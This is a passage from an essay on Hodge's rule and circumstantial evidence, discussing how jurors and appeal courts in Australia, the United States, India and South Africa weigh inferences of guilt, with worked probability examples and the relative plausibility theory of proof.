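Jurors can test an innocent explanation against one fact at a time or against all the facts together, and the answers often differ. In *Plomp v The Queen* (1963), a woman died at dusk while surfing alone with her husband in apparently good conditions. He had proposed marriage to another woman, telling her he was a widower. Swimmers sometimes drown in good conditions, and a man may lie to a lover about his wife without wanting her dead, so neither fact alone excludes innocence. But if the husband was innocent, his wife happened to die by accident while alone with him, when he was already claiming to be a widower. The High Court of Australia held that the jury could convict him.

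Hodge's rule applies to the evidence as a whole. Alderson told the jury that the facts, in the plural, had to be inconsistent with any other rational conclusion. A common mistake is to discard any item of evidence that has an innocent explanation. Almost every circumstance has one when taken alone, so a juror who applied the rule this way would hardly ever convict.

### Links and strands

In *Regina v Exall And Others* (1866), Chief Baron Pollock compared circumstantial evidence to a rope made of several cords rather than to a chain, which falls if any one link breaks. One strand of the rope may be too weak to hold the weight, but three together may be strong enough. In the same way, several circumstances that each raise only a suspicion may together prove guilt.

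Pollock's comparison to a cord fits most circumstantial evidence, but some cases contain a chain, and Indian courts still require a complete chain of evidence. To convict Krall, the jurors had to conclude that Alice Queirolo was dead, that somebody had killed her and that Krall was the killer. If any of these conclusions was false, he was not guilty of murdering her, however strong the evidence for the other two.

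Suppose guilt depends on five such facts, each 95% probable and independent of the others. The probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A juror who finds each fact nearly certain may not notice the almost one in four chance that at least one is false. Each fact would have to be about 99% probable for the probability of all five to reach 95%. Hamer, in *The Continuing Saga of the Chamberlain Direction* (1997), points out that the common saying that a chain is as strong as its weakest link ignores the doubts about the other links.

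Strands combine differently. Suppose somebody stole an outboard motor from a boatyard one night, and 1,001 people in the town could have done it. Martin is one of them, so before any other evidence the odds that he is the thief are 1 to 1,000. Then the police learn four things about him. His phone was near the yard that night, he had the yard's blue paint on his boots, he knew the code for the gate, and his fingerprints were on the shed. Assume that each fact would certainly be true of the thief and is true of one innocent person in ten. Each then has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the facts are independent, each multiplies the odds by 10:

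1/1,000 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10/1

The odds are now 10 to 1 that Martin is the thief, a probability of about 91%. Counting people gives the same answer. Of the 1,000 innocent people, 100 had their phones near the yard. Ten of those would also have the paint on their boots, and one of the ten would also know the code. The number who would have left fingerprints as well is 0.1 on average. A juror who considers any one of the four facts alone will find that it fits 100 innocent people, but probably no innocent person fits all four.

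### Facts with a common cause

This calculation is weak because it assumes the facts are independent. An innocent person whose phone was near the yard would then be no more likely than anyone else to have the yard's paint on his boots, which is plainly wrong if some of the innocent people work there.

Suppose 20 of them do, and all four facts are true of each of the 20. Each fact can still be true of only 100 innocent people, but at least 20 innocent people fit all the evidence, whereas the multiplication predicted 0.1. If nobody knows whether Martin works at the yard, the odds are about 20 to 1 *against* his being the thief. The four facts together have a likelihood ratio of about 50 instead of 10,000.

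Hamer explains that avoiding this error requires working out the ratio for each new fact on the assumption that the earlier ones are already known. If the four facts are independent among the 980 innocent people who don't work at the yard, the phone's ratio is still 10, but the paint's falls to 3.8, the gate code's to 1.3 and the fingerprints' to 1.02. The fingerprints would have been as strong as the phone if they had come first, but they add almost nothing once the other facts have made it likely that an innocent man with this profile works at the yard. Schum and Martin's students made a similar mistake when they gave too much weight to the coat found where a witness had already placed the defendant.

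Dependence can also make evidence stronger. Plenty of innocent people might have had $125 in their pockets on the day of the robbery in *Nelson*, but very few would have had exactly the part of the stolen money that Brewton didn't have. Dependence between links also strengthens a chain. If all five links rest on one witness who is either right about everything or wrong about everything, the chain is 95% probable, rather than the 77% it would be if the links were independent.

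### Which facts need proof of their own

Lindy Chamberlain said a dingo had taken her two-month-old baby. The prosecution alleged that she had cut the baby's throat in the family car, and it relied partly on tests that appeared to show traces of a baby's blood there. The defence cast doubt on the tests. In *Chamberlain v The Queen (No 2)* (1984), Chief Justice Gibbs and Justice Mason of the High Court of Australia agreed that jurors could infer guilt from a combination of facts, none of which would support it alone. But they said jurors could use a fact this way only if they were satisfied of it beyond reasonable doubt. A majority thought the jury should not have relied on the blood evidence, but the court still upheld her conviction. It later emerged that the splashes in the car were not blood.

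The requirement is close to the first of Starkie's four. Its apparent logic is that a conclusion can hardly be certain if the facts behind it are doubtful, but Hamer quotes a counterexample from the evidence scholar Richard Eggleston. If someone tosses a fair coin ten times, nobody can be sure that any particular toss came up heads, but it is 99.9% certain that at least one did. Justice Deane, dissenting in *Chamberlain*, made the same point about trials. He said that if guilt depends on each of four matters, the prosecution must prove all four beyond reasonable doubt. But if any one of two hundred matters would establish guilt, he thought it "absurd" to make jurors disregard each one that they weren't sure of.

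The High Court adopted Deane's distinction in *Shepherd v The Queen* (1990). James Shepherd had been convicted of conspiring to import heroin. Gregoire and Nedim describe three kinds of evidence against him. Two police officers said they had been in a cell with him when the head of the drug ring told him to take over the business. Members of the ring testified against him in exchange for immunity, and bank records appeared to show him sharing the profits. A juror might distrust the ring members because of their immunity deals, but could trust them more after finding that the officers' testimony and the bank records supported their accounts.

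Justice Dawson held that a fact used to infer guilt needs proof beyond reasonable doubt only if it is an indispensable link in the reasoning. None of the evidence against Shepherd was indispensable. The jurors still had to be satisfied that all of it together left no reasonable explanation consistent with innocence, so the requirement from Hodge's Case applied to the evidence as a whole.

Dawson said this was what Gibbs and Mason had meant. Hamer argues convincingly that it wasn't, because they had imposed their requirement on facts that work in combination, had not mentioned indispensable links, and had considered and rejected Eggleston's criticism.

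*Shepherd* is the better rule, because a doubtful fact can still help to prove guilt. Suppose again that a guilty man would certainly have been in the lane and an innocent one had a one in ten chance of being there. A poor witness, who is wrong one time in five, says the accused was there. That testimony is about three times as likely if the accused is guilty (0.8 against 0.26), but under *Chamberlain* jurors would have to ignore it. The stricter rule does have a practical advantage. Jurors may treat a doubtful blood test as certain, and the rule prevents this by making them set the test aside.

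The law on what judges should tell jurors differs within Australia. In Victoria, a 2015 statute abolished the *Shepherd* direction, and judges there may tell jurors that only the elements of the offence and the absence of a defence need proof beyond reasonable doubt. The High Court of Australia's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Benjamin Roder (a pseudonym)* (2024) concerned a man awaiting trial on 27 charges of sexual offences against two children. The trial judge had planned to tell jurors that they must be sure of each charged act before using it as evidence that the man had a tendency to commit such acts. The court held that this would be wrong even without the statute, unless the tendency was indispensable to proving guilt. Even under the statute, however, jurors can't logically be sure that a man is guilty if they reasonably doubt a fact that must be true for him to be guilty.

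### The case for "Mr X"

Appeal judges can also go wrong by dividing up the evidence. In October 2002 Ana Hardwick's parents found her dead in her bedroom near Canberra. Somebody had killed her by compressing her neck, and there had been a fire in the room. She had separated from Steven Hillier after twelve years, and a court had recently ordered that their two children live with her. The prosecution argued that Hillier killed her to get the children back. He had been alone on the night she probably died, and DNA consistent with his was on her pyjama collar. His fingertips had chemical damage, which the prosecution said he had inflicted to spoil his fingerprints. The jury convicted him.

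Two of the three judges on the local Court of Appeal thought there was a real possibility that somebody else had killed her. They pointed to DNA from an unidentified person on another part of the collar, unidentified hair and fingerprints, footprints in the soot, bruises on her wrists, and marks on the bed-head that handcuffs could have made. Hillier's lawyer had suggested at trial that a "Mr X" might have visited her.

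In *The Queen v Hillier* (2007), the High Court of Australia rejected this reasoning because courts must not consider a circumstantial case "piecemeal". The two judges had considered the facts that suggested another man together, but separately from the evidence against Hillier, which they admitted gave "ample grounds for grave suspicion". They had also left out Hillier's own testimony. French and colleagues thought the Queensland judges later made a similar mistake by giving too little weight to Baden-Clay's testimony.

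The Mr X hypothesis could explain the unidentified DNA and perhaps the bruises, but not Hillier's DNA or his damaged fingertips. Some of the other facts could be explained without Mr X. The footprints may have been her father's, and the only handcuffs police found appeared to be in their original packaging.

### One explanation or several

An innocent account has to cover all the evidence, and it becomes less reasonable with each separate coincidence it needs. Suppose the boatyard's records show that Martin never worked there. He says that he was visiting a friend nearby, that the paint came from an old dinghy, that he overheard the gate code in a pub, and that he once sheltered from the rain against the shed. Any one of these could easily be true. But if each kind of coincidence happens to one innocent person in ten, and they are unconnected, all four happen to only one in 10,000. A juror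 who acquits because each explanation is possible is again considering the evidence one item at a time. Martin's defence is itself a chain, since he needs an innocent explanation for every fact. If he had worked at the yard, his job would have been an ordinary explanation for all of them, and the prosecution would have had to exclude it.

Jurors can take this too far by mistaking the figure of one in 10,000 for the probability that Martin is innocent. If 1,000 innocent people could have stolen the motor, the figure gives odds of only 10 to 1 that he is guilty. An innocent explanation also doesn't have to be probable. The Judicial Commission of NSW advises judges that no standard of proof applies to such an explanation, and that it need only raise a reasonable doubt.

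Hillier's innocence required fewer coincidences than the list of evidence suggests. He would have been unhappy about losing the children whether or not he killed their mother, and a defence expert thought the children could have carried his DNA to her pyjamas. He had a separate explanation for his damaged fingertips, which he blamed on cleaning chemicals. The High Court did not decide whether the verdict was reasonable, and sent the case back for another appeal hearing.

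According to *Was Steven Hillier Guilty of murder?* (bundah, 2012), a post on a Canberra news site by a reader who thought he was, that hearing led to a retrial, where a judge sitting without a jury acquitted Hillier in 2010. The judge found the motive proved, but was not satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that the DNA was Hillier's or, if it was, that it hadn't arrived by contamination or indirect transfer. The laboratory had kept items from his home in the room where the pyjamas were drying. Under *Shepherd*, the DNA had to be proved beyond reasonable doubt only if the case would fail without it. It arguably would have, because the rest of the evidence did little to place him in her house.

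### One inconsistent fact

A juror applying Hodge's rule should first look for any fact that must be true if the accused is guilty, and be sure that it is true. The juror should then consider the rest of the evidence together, without treating facts that share a cause as independent, and ask whether any reasonable account of innocence fits all of it.

Alderson's remark that one inconsistent circumstance destroys the hypothesis of guilt seems to conflict with this, since it lets a single fact outweigh all the others. The remark is correct if the fact is certain and truly inconsistent with guilt. A man who was in another town during the murder did not commit it in person, and no number of incriminating facts can change that. In terms of likelihood ratios, the fact multiplies the odds of guilt by zero.

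But jurors usually have only evidence of such a fact. Suppose the other evidence makes the odds of guilt 1,000 to 1, and then a witness says that the accused was in another town. Suppose also that she would say this half the time if he were innocent and once in a hundred times if he were guilty. Her testimony then divides the odds by 50, reducing them to 20 to 1. The chance that he is innocent has risen from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 21, which may well be a reasonable doubt, but her testimony has not ruled out guilt. This is why Starkie advised caution with such facts.

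Alderson's remark also doesn't apply to a fact that merely suggests innocence. The unidentified DNA on Ana Hardwick's collar might have come from her killer, but it could have been there even if Hillier killed her. It was a reason to doubt his guilt, and the jurors had to weigh it with the rest of the evidence.

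## The rule as a test applied by judges and appeal courts

A defendant convicted by a jury can still argue on appeal that the evidence was insufficient. *State Supreme Court affirms 2020 murder conviction* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reports that Shawnee Krall did so in North Dakota, and that he also challenged the judge's refusal to give the jury instructions he had requested. He lost on both points, but they are separate questions, and a court that does not instruct jurors on Hodge's rule can still use it to review their verdict.

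The redundancy argument depends on how jurors will react to the formula, so it is a weak objection to judges applying the formula themselves. Judges should know that it doesn't create a second standard of proof. They also publish reasons, so a reader can see which innocent explanation they considered and whether it was reasonable.

In Minnesota the test for judges grew out of the instruction for jurors. Justice Lillehaug traced its history in a dissent in the Minnesota Supreme Court's *State v. Harris* (2017). In 1887 the court approved an instruction much like Alderson's. In 1928 it turned the instruction into a standard of review by citing that decision when it reviewed a larceny verdict. The standard of review is still in force, but Minnesota judges no longer have to give the instruction, and the Minnesota Supreme Court (2015) found no error when a trial judge refused to give it.

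### *Jackson v. Virginia*

Most American courts review convictions by a test the U.S. Supreme Court set in *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979). James Jackson admitted shooting a woman but said he had not planned to kill her. A judge sitting without a jury convicted him of premeditated murder. The Supreme Court held that a conviction satisfies the Constitution if, viewing the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, *any* rational jury or trial judge could have found every element of the crime proved beyond reasonable doubt. Citing *Holland*, the Court refused to require the prosecution to rule out every hypothesis except guilt.

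A court applying *Jackson* assumes that the fact-finder believed the prosecution's witnesses and, where the facts would support either of two inferences, was entitled to choose the one that pointed to guilt. A court applying Hodge's rule can defer to the fact-finder about which witnesses to believe and still decide for itself whether the innocent inference is reasonable.

Suppose a jury convicts Ruth, the garden-centre employee whose colleague Colin also had a key and the code to the safe. Reasonable people could disagree about whether Colin might have taken the money. Under *Jackson*, Ruth's appeal fails because some rational jurors would reject that explanation. Under Hodge's rule, the appeal judges must decide for themselves, and must acquit her if they think Colin's guilt is a reasonable possibility. Ruth would win under both tests if the explanation were so good that no rational juror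 could reject it, and lose under both if it were absurd. The tests can give different results only where rational people could disagree, and the dispute is over whether the jury's judgment or the appeal judges' should then prevail.

### The car bought for the gunman

On the evening of 10 September 2021, a gunman chased Abdi Abdi near an apartment complex in Moorhead, Minnesota, and shot him dead. Ibrahim Isaac was about 100 miles away, driving home. A judge sitting without a jury convicted Isaac of premeditated murder as the gunman's accomplice and sentenced him to life in prison without release. The prosecution had to prove that Isaac knew the gunman was going to commit murder and that he meant to help. In the Minnesota Supreme Court's *State of Minnesota vs. Ibrahim Abdiaziz Isaac* (2024), the dispute was about that knowledge, and all the evidence of it was circumstantial. Hodge's rule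 would not have applied to this question under the Canadian limit from *Mitchell*, but Minnesota's test also covers the mental element.

The judges first resolved every question of fact in favour of the verdict to identify what they call the circumstances proved. This left them with the following account.

The gunman contacted a car dealer in the Fargo-Moorhead area about a Chrysler 200, and later drove there with Isaac. The dealer thought the car was more for the gunman than for Isaac. The two men asked for black wheel rims, and the dealer had some painted before Isaac bought the car in his own name. At about 6.30 p.m. Isaac filled the Chrysler with petrol and set off for home in his own car. The gunman stayed behind with the Chrysler, followed the victim's car from a shop, and shot the victim between 8.03 and 8.04 p.m. He rang Isaac at 8.08 and again at 8.11, when Isaac turned round and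 drove back to meet him.

Isaac's later conduct looked bad. He registered the Chrysler about ten minutes after police arrested the gunman. He told a detective that he had no idea how the gunman had got the car, and denied having been in Moorhead. Police found three bullets in his bedroom that had the same stamp as one of the twelve cartridges at the scene. They eventually arrested him at an industrial workshop where he seems to have been hiding.

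At the second step the judges no longer deferred, and asked whether the circumstances proved, taken as a whole, were consistent with guilt and inconsistent with any rational hypothesis of innocence. They found it reasonable to infer that Isaac had learned of the plan only at 8.08, when the gunman rang him. He had been driving away for more than an hour and turned back only after that call. A detective testified that the two men had not spoken by phone between leaving the dealer and the killing, and that their records contained no messages about a plan.

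The court accepted that no one could reasonably think Isaac innocent of helping the gunman after the murder. But the prosecution had charged him with helping to commit it, and someone who learns of a killing four minutes after it happens may hide and lie just as an accomplice would. The court reversed the conviction. It could also have noted that Isaac's own name was on the car's paperwork, which he might have been expected to avoid if he had known what the car was for.

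The conviction would probably have survived under *Jackson*. A rational judge could have thought it too much of a coincidence that Isaac bought and fuelled a car for a close associate who used it in a murder within two hours, and could have taken the bullets and the lies as signs that Isaac had known of the plan. One judge did find him guilty, and a court applying *Jackson* would have had to presume that, wherever the facts allowed two inferences, that judge drew the one against Isaac. The outcome isn't certain, because nothing Isaac said or did before 8.08 shows that he knew of a plan, and some courts would call the inference that he did a guess even under this more deferential test.

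Minnesota's test is less generous to the accused than it first appears, because the innocent hypothesis has to fit the facts as the prosecution's side of the case presents them. Isaac's did, since it rested on phone records and the times of his journey, which nobody disputed. If Isaac had testified that the gunman said he wanted the car for work, and the trial judge had disbelieved him, the first step would have removed that testimony before the court looked for innocent explanations.

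### A pistol in the roof lining

The prosecution in *Isaac* asked the court to abandon its test, and the court refused in a footnote. It had given its reasons seven years earlier in *Harris*, which also shows both tests applied to the same facts.

Police stopped a Cadillac to arrest a passenger. The driver, Carlos Harris, had kept going for about three blocks after an officer switched on his lights and siren. An officer searching the car saw the butt of a pistol between the lowered roof lining and the roof, to the right of the driver's seat and slightly behind it. The pistol carried DNA from at least five people, and the test excluded about three-quarters of the population but none of the three men in the car. The law barred Harris from having a gun, and a jury convicted him of possessing the pistol.

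The majority upheld a lower court's reversal because it was reasonable to infer that Harris didn't know the gun was there. The car belonged to his brother. The officer had not noticed the gun at once, and someone without police training might not have recognised it in the dark. Harris could have been slow to stop because he knew that police wanted his passenger. The DNA added little, since about one person in four would have got the same result. Lillehaug applied *Jackson* and would have restored the conviction. He could not say that the evidence was too weak for jurors to convict, because the gun was visible from inside the car and within Harris's reach, and Harris had been slow to stop and had lowered his hands when told to show them.

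Prosecutors had argued that the test rested on an outdated distrust of circumstantial evidence. The majority denied this and agreed that DNA and fingerprints can be very reliable. It defended the test by arguing that circumstantial evidence requires a further inference, which is Berger's second possible source of error. The prosecutors also pointed to a "dramatic increase" in reversals since 2010. The majority replied that they had counted only reversals, not appeals, and had not tried to show that many of the reversals were wrong.

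The majority's answer to the charge that it was doing the jury's work is less convincing. It said that jurors decide which witnesses to believe, that the first step protects those decisions, and that drawing inferences isn't fact-finding. But whether Harris knew about the gun is plainly a question of fact, and it could only be answered by inference. The distinction makes more sense if it is about who is better placed to judge. Jurors see and hear the witnesses, which helps them decide who is honest but not what follows from an undisputed phone record. They may still have another advantage over appeal judges in drawing inferences, since twelve people from the community probably know more between them than a bench of lawyers about how people behave with borrowed cars and troublesome friends.

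An appeal court that wrongly finds an innocent inference reasonable frees a guilty person, while one that defers to a mistaken jury leaves an innocent person in prison. Anyone who agrees with Maimonides that the second mistake is far worse has a reason to prefer the stricter review, even if appeal judges are no better than jurors at drawing inferences.

### Confusion among judges

Judges have also found the rule confusing, as *Holland* predicted jurors would. Lillehaug wrote that he found the test very hard to apply. He could not tell whether a "circumstance" was a fact, an inference or both, and a jury that says only "guilty" doesn't reveal which facts it found. His court also had not settled what to do when the prosecution supports one element with both direct and circumstantial evidence. In *Isaac*, Justice Thissen agreed with the result but wrote separately to call the precedents confusing.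 He made a narrower complaint than Lillehaug, objecting that the court recites standard passages about respecting the jury's view of the witnesses even in cases where no witnesses conflicted, which may mislead later judges about what the passages mean.

The first difficulty is deciding when the test applies, as a July 2026 reversal by the Minnesota Court of Appeals illustrates. In *State of Minnesota vs. Abdirahman Mohamed Abdi* (2026), a man entered the lobby of a Moorhead post office at night and refused to leave. He crouched in a corner behind a rubbish bin, opened a pocketknife and traced figures of eight on the floor with its point. A clerk, who took this as a warning to keep away, retreated behind a locked door and called the police. A jury acquitted the man of assault but convicted him of burglary with a dangerous weapon, and he received 98 months in prison. Under Minnesota law, the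 knife was a dangerous weapon only if it was designed as one, or if he used it or meant to use it in a way likely to cause death or great bodily harm.

The prosecution argued that the knife was direct evidence because the jurors had seen it themselves. The judges replied that looking at a knife does not show what its maker designed it for, so the jurors had to infer that. They also reasoned that the clerk's account of how he saw the knife used was direct evidence, but that whether such use was likely to kill or seriously injure someone was an inference. The court therefore classified both questions as circumstantial, gave the jury's inferences no deference, and reversed the conviction.

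The classification hardly mattered for the knife's design. The judges thought that a folding blade of about three inches, with no feature associated with combat, did not support an inference of guilt, so the conviction would have failed under *Jackson* too. The classification mattered more for the man's intentions, because the judges thought he might simply have been fidgeting, while a rational juror who had listened to the clerk could have concluded that he was ready to stab anyone who came close. Greenstein's argument that all evidence involves inference matters in practice here, because a court that looks hard enough can find an inference in almost any element and then decide the question for itself.

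Convictions based on circumstantial evidence can survive Minnesota's test. In *State of Minnesota vs. Christopher James Colgrove* (2023), the Minnesota Supreme Court found the circumstantial evidence sufficient, over two dissents. *Minnesota Supreme Court Upholds Fravel Conviction, Life Sentence in Kingsbury Murder* (Sindt, 2026) reports another case in which the court thought guilt was the only reasonable conclusion. The court also upheld the conviction of Nicholas Firkus, who said that his wife had died when a shotgun went off during his struggle with an intruder. According to FOX 9's *Nicholas Firkus murder conviction upheld by Minnesota Supreme Court*, investigators found no sign of forced entry and no unidentified DNA on the gun. The couple were to be evicted the next day but had packed nothing, and prosecutors argued that the wife did not know about the eviction. Several justices wrote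 separately about how to apply the test, so the disagreement that Thissen described continues.

### Florida gives up the test

Florida had the same arrangement as Minnesota until 2020. Its Supreme Court withdrew the jury instruction in 1981 but kept reviewing convictions based wholly on circumstantial evidence by asking whether that evidence was inconsistent with every reasonable hypothesis of innocence. In one such review, *Herman Lindsey v. State of Florida* (2009), the court ruled that the evidence was legally insufficient to convict a man sentenced to death for a killing at a pawn shop, and ordered his acquittal.

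The Florida Supreme Court abandoned the test in *Sean Alonzo Bush vs. State of Florida* (2020). Somebody had entered Nicole Bush's house early one morning, turned off the alarm with the master code, and shot, beaten and stabbed her. Her estranged husband, Sean Bush, knew how to get in. He had researched silencers for a .22, the calibre of gun that the killer almost certainly used, and stood to receive $815,240 in life insurance. Investigators found a baseball bat hidden in a sofa and a laptop beneath a dresser. They set up cameras and let Bush back into the house, where he went to both hiding places, with the lights off in the bedroom. His DNA was on the bat, which he claimed never to have touched.

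The four justices in the majority gave three main reasons for the change. First, Florida had become an outlier, because the federal courts and most states had given up the test. Second, the test was confusing. Third, it was incoherent to judge a verdict by a standard the jurors had never heard. They wrote that it "wholly defies reason" to call a standard incorrect for a juror and appropriate for a judge. They took this third argument from the Texas court's decision in *Geesa*.

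The last of these is the most important, but it is weaker than it sounds. Jurors don't hear the *Jackson* test either. No judge tells them to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, or to convict if any rational person could. A standard of review exists to catch verdicts that the jury's own standard should have prevented, so the two need not be worded alike. And if a reasonable hypothesis of innocence is a reasonable doubt, as almost everyone agrees, jurors who heard a proper explanation of reasonable doubt heard the standard in substance. The majority's argument succeeds only if Hodge's rule demands more than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The majority based that view on the words "confusing and incorrect" in *Holland*, and on a lower court's explanation that they saw no need to repeat.

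Justice Labarga would have kept the test. He argued that circumstantial evidence requires a leap in reasoning that direct evidence does not, and that *Jackson* is only a constitutional minimum, which states may exceed to guard against wrongful convictions. He wrote that the test had worked for more than a century without producing one-sided results. He also thought Bush guilty under either standard. The change in the law therefore did not affect the outcome, and the case does not illustrate what would be lost by abandoning the test.

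John Garcia's case was a better test of the change. Garcia was having an affair with Larissa Macriello when she disappeared from Miami in June 2013. Nobody found her body. The prosecution argued that Garcia had killed her on 4 June for her savings. On 5 June he drove her car to a cash machine and withdrew $500 with her card. He also paid in two cheques from her for $20,000 each, although a document examiner thought she had probably written them herself. Her car smelled of cleaning agents, but tests found no blood. He lied to the police about the withdrawals and about having driven the car. A jury convicted him of murder.

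An appeal court reversed that verdict in 2019 under the old test. The Florida Supreme Court (2022) told it to reconsider the case under the new one. In the Florida Third District Court of Appeal's *John Garcia v. The State of Florida* (2023), the judges reconsidered and again reversed the murder conviction. They accepted that jurors could infer from Macriello's sudden silence that she was dead. But to find that Garcia had killed her, the jurors had to assume that she died on 4 June and then base further inferences on that assumption.

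The judges relied on a 1923 Florida rule against "pyramiding" inferences. They held that it had survived *Bush*, but asked the state's Supreme Court whether it had. The rule now serves part of the purpose that Hodge's rule used to serve, but crudely, because the number of inferences is a poor measure of the total doubt in them. A chain of four independent inferences, each 99% probable, is about 96% probable as a whole, which is better than a single inference at 80%. In Garcia's case there was plenty of doubt, because the evidence did not establish when, where or how Macriello died.

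### Statutes and other states

The legislatures of Louisiana and Georgia have written the rule into statute, so the courts there cannot simply abolish it. Under Louisiana's statute, the evidence must exclude every reasonable hypothesis of innocence, "assuming every fact to be proved that the evidence tends to prove". That assumption resembles Minnesota's first step. But Louisiana's courts treat the statute as a guide to applying *Jackson*, not as a stricter test. If the jurors reasonably rejected the defendant's explanation, the appeal fails unless some other explanation raises a reasonable doubt. Georgia's statute requires the proved facts to exclude every reasonable hypothesis except guilt, and its appeal courts generally leave it to the jury to decide which hypotheses are reasonable. Courts in both states apply the words of Hodge's rule with much of the deference that *Jackson* gives to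 juries, and Isaac might well have lost his appeal there.

Tennessee made the same change before Florida did. In *State v. Dorantes* (2011), its Supreme Court adopted the *Jackson* test for both direct and circumstantial evidence and dropped its requirement that the prosecution exclude every reasonable hypothesis other than guilt.

New York takes the opposite approach to Minnesota, much as Indiana did for most of the twentieth century. If a case is wholly circumstantial and the defence asks, a New York judge must tell jurors that the facts have to exclude every reasonable hypothesis of innocence, a duty the state's highest court confirmed in *People v. Hardy* (2015). When that court reviews the sufficiency of the evidence, however, it asks only whether a rational person could have reached the verdict. This arrangement has some merit, because the jurors who choose between the inferences hear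 the warning. Its weakness is that nobody can check whether they followed it, though New York's intermediate appeal courts may also weigh the evidence for themselves.

### Where judges find the facts

India and South Africa have abolished juries, so the rule there governs how trial judges reason, and they must explain their reasoning in a written judgment.

The leading Indian case is *Sharad Birdhichand Sarda v. State of Maharashtra* (1984). A young wife had died of cyanide poisoning a few months after her wedding, and the lower courts had sentenced her husband to death for murder. The Supreme Court of India acquitted him because she might have killed herself. It set out five principles, the first four of which repeat Starkie's requirements for circumstantial proof from a century and a half earlier, in places word for word. But the fourth now requires the court to exclude every "possible"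 hypothesis except guilt, which nobody could do if the word had its ordinary meaning. Under the fifth, the chain of evidence must be so complete that it leaves no reasonable ground for a conclusion consistent with innocence, and must show that in all human probability the accused did the act. Judges need to read the two principles together, because the fifth supplies the word "reasonable".

In *Vaibhav v. State of Maharashtra* (2025), the Supreme Court of India reached a result much like the one in *Isaac*. A student's friend had died in the student's home from a bullet fired from the student's father's pistol. The student had moved the body and cleaned up, which the lower courts took as evidence of murder. The Supreme Court thought the friend might have shot himself by accident while handling the gun, and that the student might have panicked. It acquitted the student of murder but upheld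 his conviction for concealing evidence.

South African judges use a shorter formula from *R v Blom* (1939), which they call the two cardinal rules of logic. The inference of guilt must be consistent with all the proved facts, and those facts must exclude every other reasonable inference. Alderson put both ideas to Hodge's jury. Rules of logic ought to apply to any inference, so the name doesn't imply that circumstantial evidence has its own standard of proof. But logic alone can't show which inferences are reasonable. In *Rohde v S* (2021), a man said his wife had hanged herself in a hotel bathroom, and the prosecution said he had killed her and staged the hanging. Both accounts explained the cord round her neck. The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld his murder conviction because it preferred the prosecution's medical evidence about how she had died.

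An appeal court can see from a written judgment whether the trial judge considered an innocent explanation and why the judge rejected it. In *Dansie v The Queen* (2022), the High Court of Australia held that the appeal court must do more than check whether those reasons make sense. Peter Dansie's wife, who used a wheelchair, had drowned in a pond in an Adelaide park while he was with her. He said it was an accident. A judge sitting without a jury found that he had pushed her in deliberately, and a majority of the appeal court thought it had been open to the judge to reject the possibility of an accident.

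The High Court unanimously held that the majority had asked the wrong question. Appeal judges must assess the whole of the evidence independently and decide whether they themselves have a reasonable doubt. If they do, they must normally set the conviction aside, unless the trial judge's advantage in seeing and hearing the witnesses can resolve the doubt. The court sent Dansie's case back for a fresh hearing on that basis.

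This kind of review freed Coughlan, whose house had exploded. Like Minnesota's review, it gives no deference to the fact-finder's inferences, but it has two advantages. First, Australian judges don't have to begin by discarding everything that conflicts with the verdict, so they can consider a defence witness whom the fact-finder may have been wrong to disbelieve. Second, the same review applies to direct evidence, so they never have to decide whether evidence is direct or circumstantial, as the Minnesota judges had to with the pocketknife.

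## The rule and proof by comparing explanations

Australian appeal judges review every conviction in the same way, whether the evidence was direct or circumstantial. Some theorists of evidence think jurors also reason about both kinds in the same way. According to their theory, known as relative plausibility, a juror looks for the account of events that best explains the evidence, whether that evidence is an eyewitness's testimony or buried money. The theory is mainly the work of two American law professors, Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen, whose reading of the criminal standard comes close to Hodge's rule.

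### How explanations lead to verdicts

In *Juridical Proof and the Best Explanation*, Pardo and Allen (2008) start from what philosophers call inference to the best explanation. People often accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its available rivals. If the newspaper reports that the Chicago Cubs won yesterday, readers believe it because a win best explains the report. If police find a man's DNA at a crime scene, they infer that he was there at some time, although somebody could have planted it.

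Pardo and Allen claim that people judge how probable an account is partly by asking how well it would explain the evidence if it were true. They prefer this theory to ones in which jurors calculate the probability of guilt, because they think jurors would have to make up the numbers. The "best" explanation can't simply mean the most probable one, or the theory would be trivial.

The reasoning has two steps, and the first is to think of possible explanations. At a trial, the parties supply most of them. The prosecution offers an account containing every element of the crime, and the defence may offer one that lacks at least one element. Jurors can also construct their own, but they mostly assume that each side has offered the account that helps it most. Pardo and Allen point out that this assumption can be wrong. They mention a sixteen-year-old girl who was convicted of shooting a cab driver.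 She never revealed that she had had a sexual relationship with him, though doing so might have helped her.

In the second step, jurors choose among the explanations. Other things being equal, an explanation is better if it is consistent and simple, accounts for more facts and more kinds of fact, fits what people already believe about the world, and doesn't depend on assumptions added only to save it. Pardo and Allen give no formula for weighing these qualities.

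How well an account explains a fact also depends on what the parties dispute. Suppose a woman finds her necklace in her maid's pocket. The maid's guilt explains the discovery well if everyone agrees that somebody stole the necklace, but much less well if the maid says it was a gift, because a gift would also explain why she had it. A juror therefore can't tell how much a circumstance proves without knowing the alternative, which is a good reason to look for alternatives before deciding that a circumstance is damning.

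Wills would have disliked this theory, since he denied that a hypothesis gains any support from accounting for all the facts. Pardo and Allen think it does. A burglary explains a broken window, and the broken window is in turn a reason to believe there was a burglary. They acknowledge that this looks circular but consider it harmless, because scientists reason the same way.

Wills was right that explanatory power alone is not enough, as an example in Günther and Friedrich (2026), *A Bayesian Justification for the Scenario Approach to Legal Proof*, shows. Suppose aliens killed a woman and then arranged all the evidence exactly as the police found it. This account explains all the evidence, but nobody should believe it, because an account must also be reasonably likely before the evidence comes in. Pardo and Allen allow for that when they ask how well an account fits people's beliefs about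 the world, so Wills's objection does not defeat their full list of criteria.

### From a civil claim to a criminal charge

Suppose the garden centre sues Ruth for the £4,000 missing from its safe. According to Pardo and Allen, jurors in an ordinary civil case should find for whichever side the best explanation favours. The garden centre wins if the best explanation is that Ruth took the money, even if it is also plausible that Colin took it. If the two explanations are equally good or equally bad, the garden centre loses because it has the burden of proof. Some civil claims in American law require "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard under which the claimant's explanation must be clearly better than its rivals.

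If the state prosecutes Ruth, jurors must acquit her when any sufficiently plausible explanation is consistent with her innocence, even though her guilt explains the evidence better. They should convict only if there is a plausible explanation on which she is guilty and none on which she is innocent, so they must also acquit if both sides offer implausible accounts. Pardo and Allen defend this no-plausible-alternative test by arguing that a plausible innocent explanation has some real chance of being true, and that this chance is a reasonable doubt.

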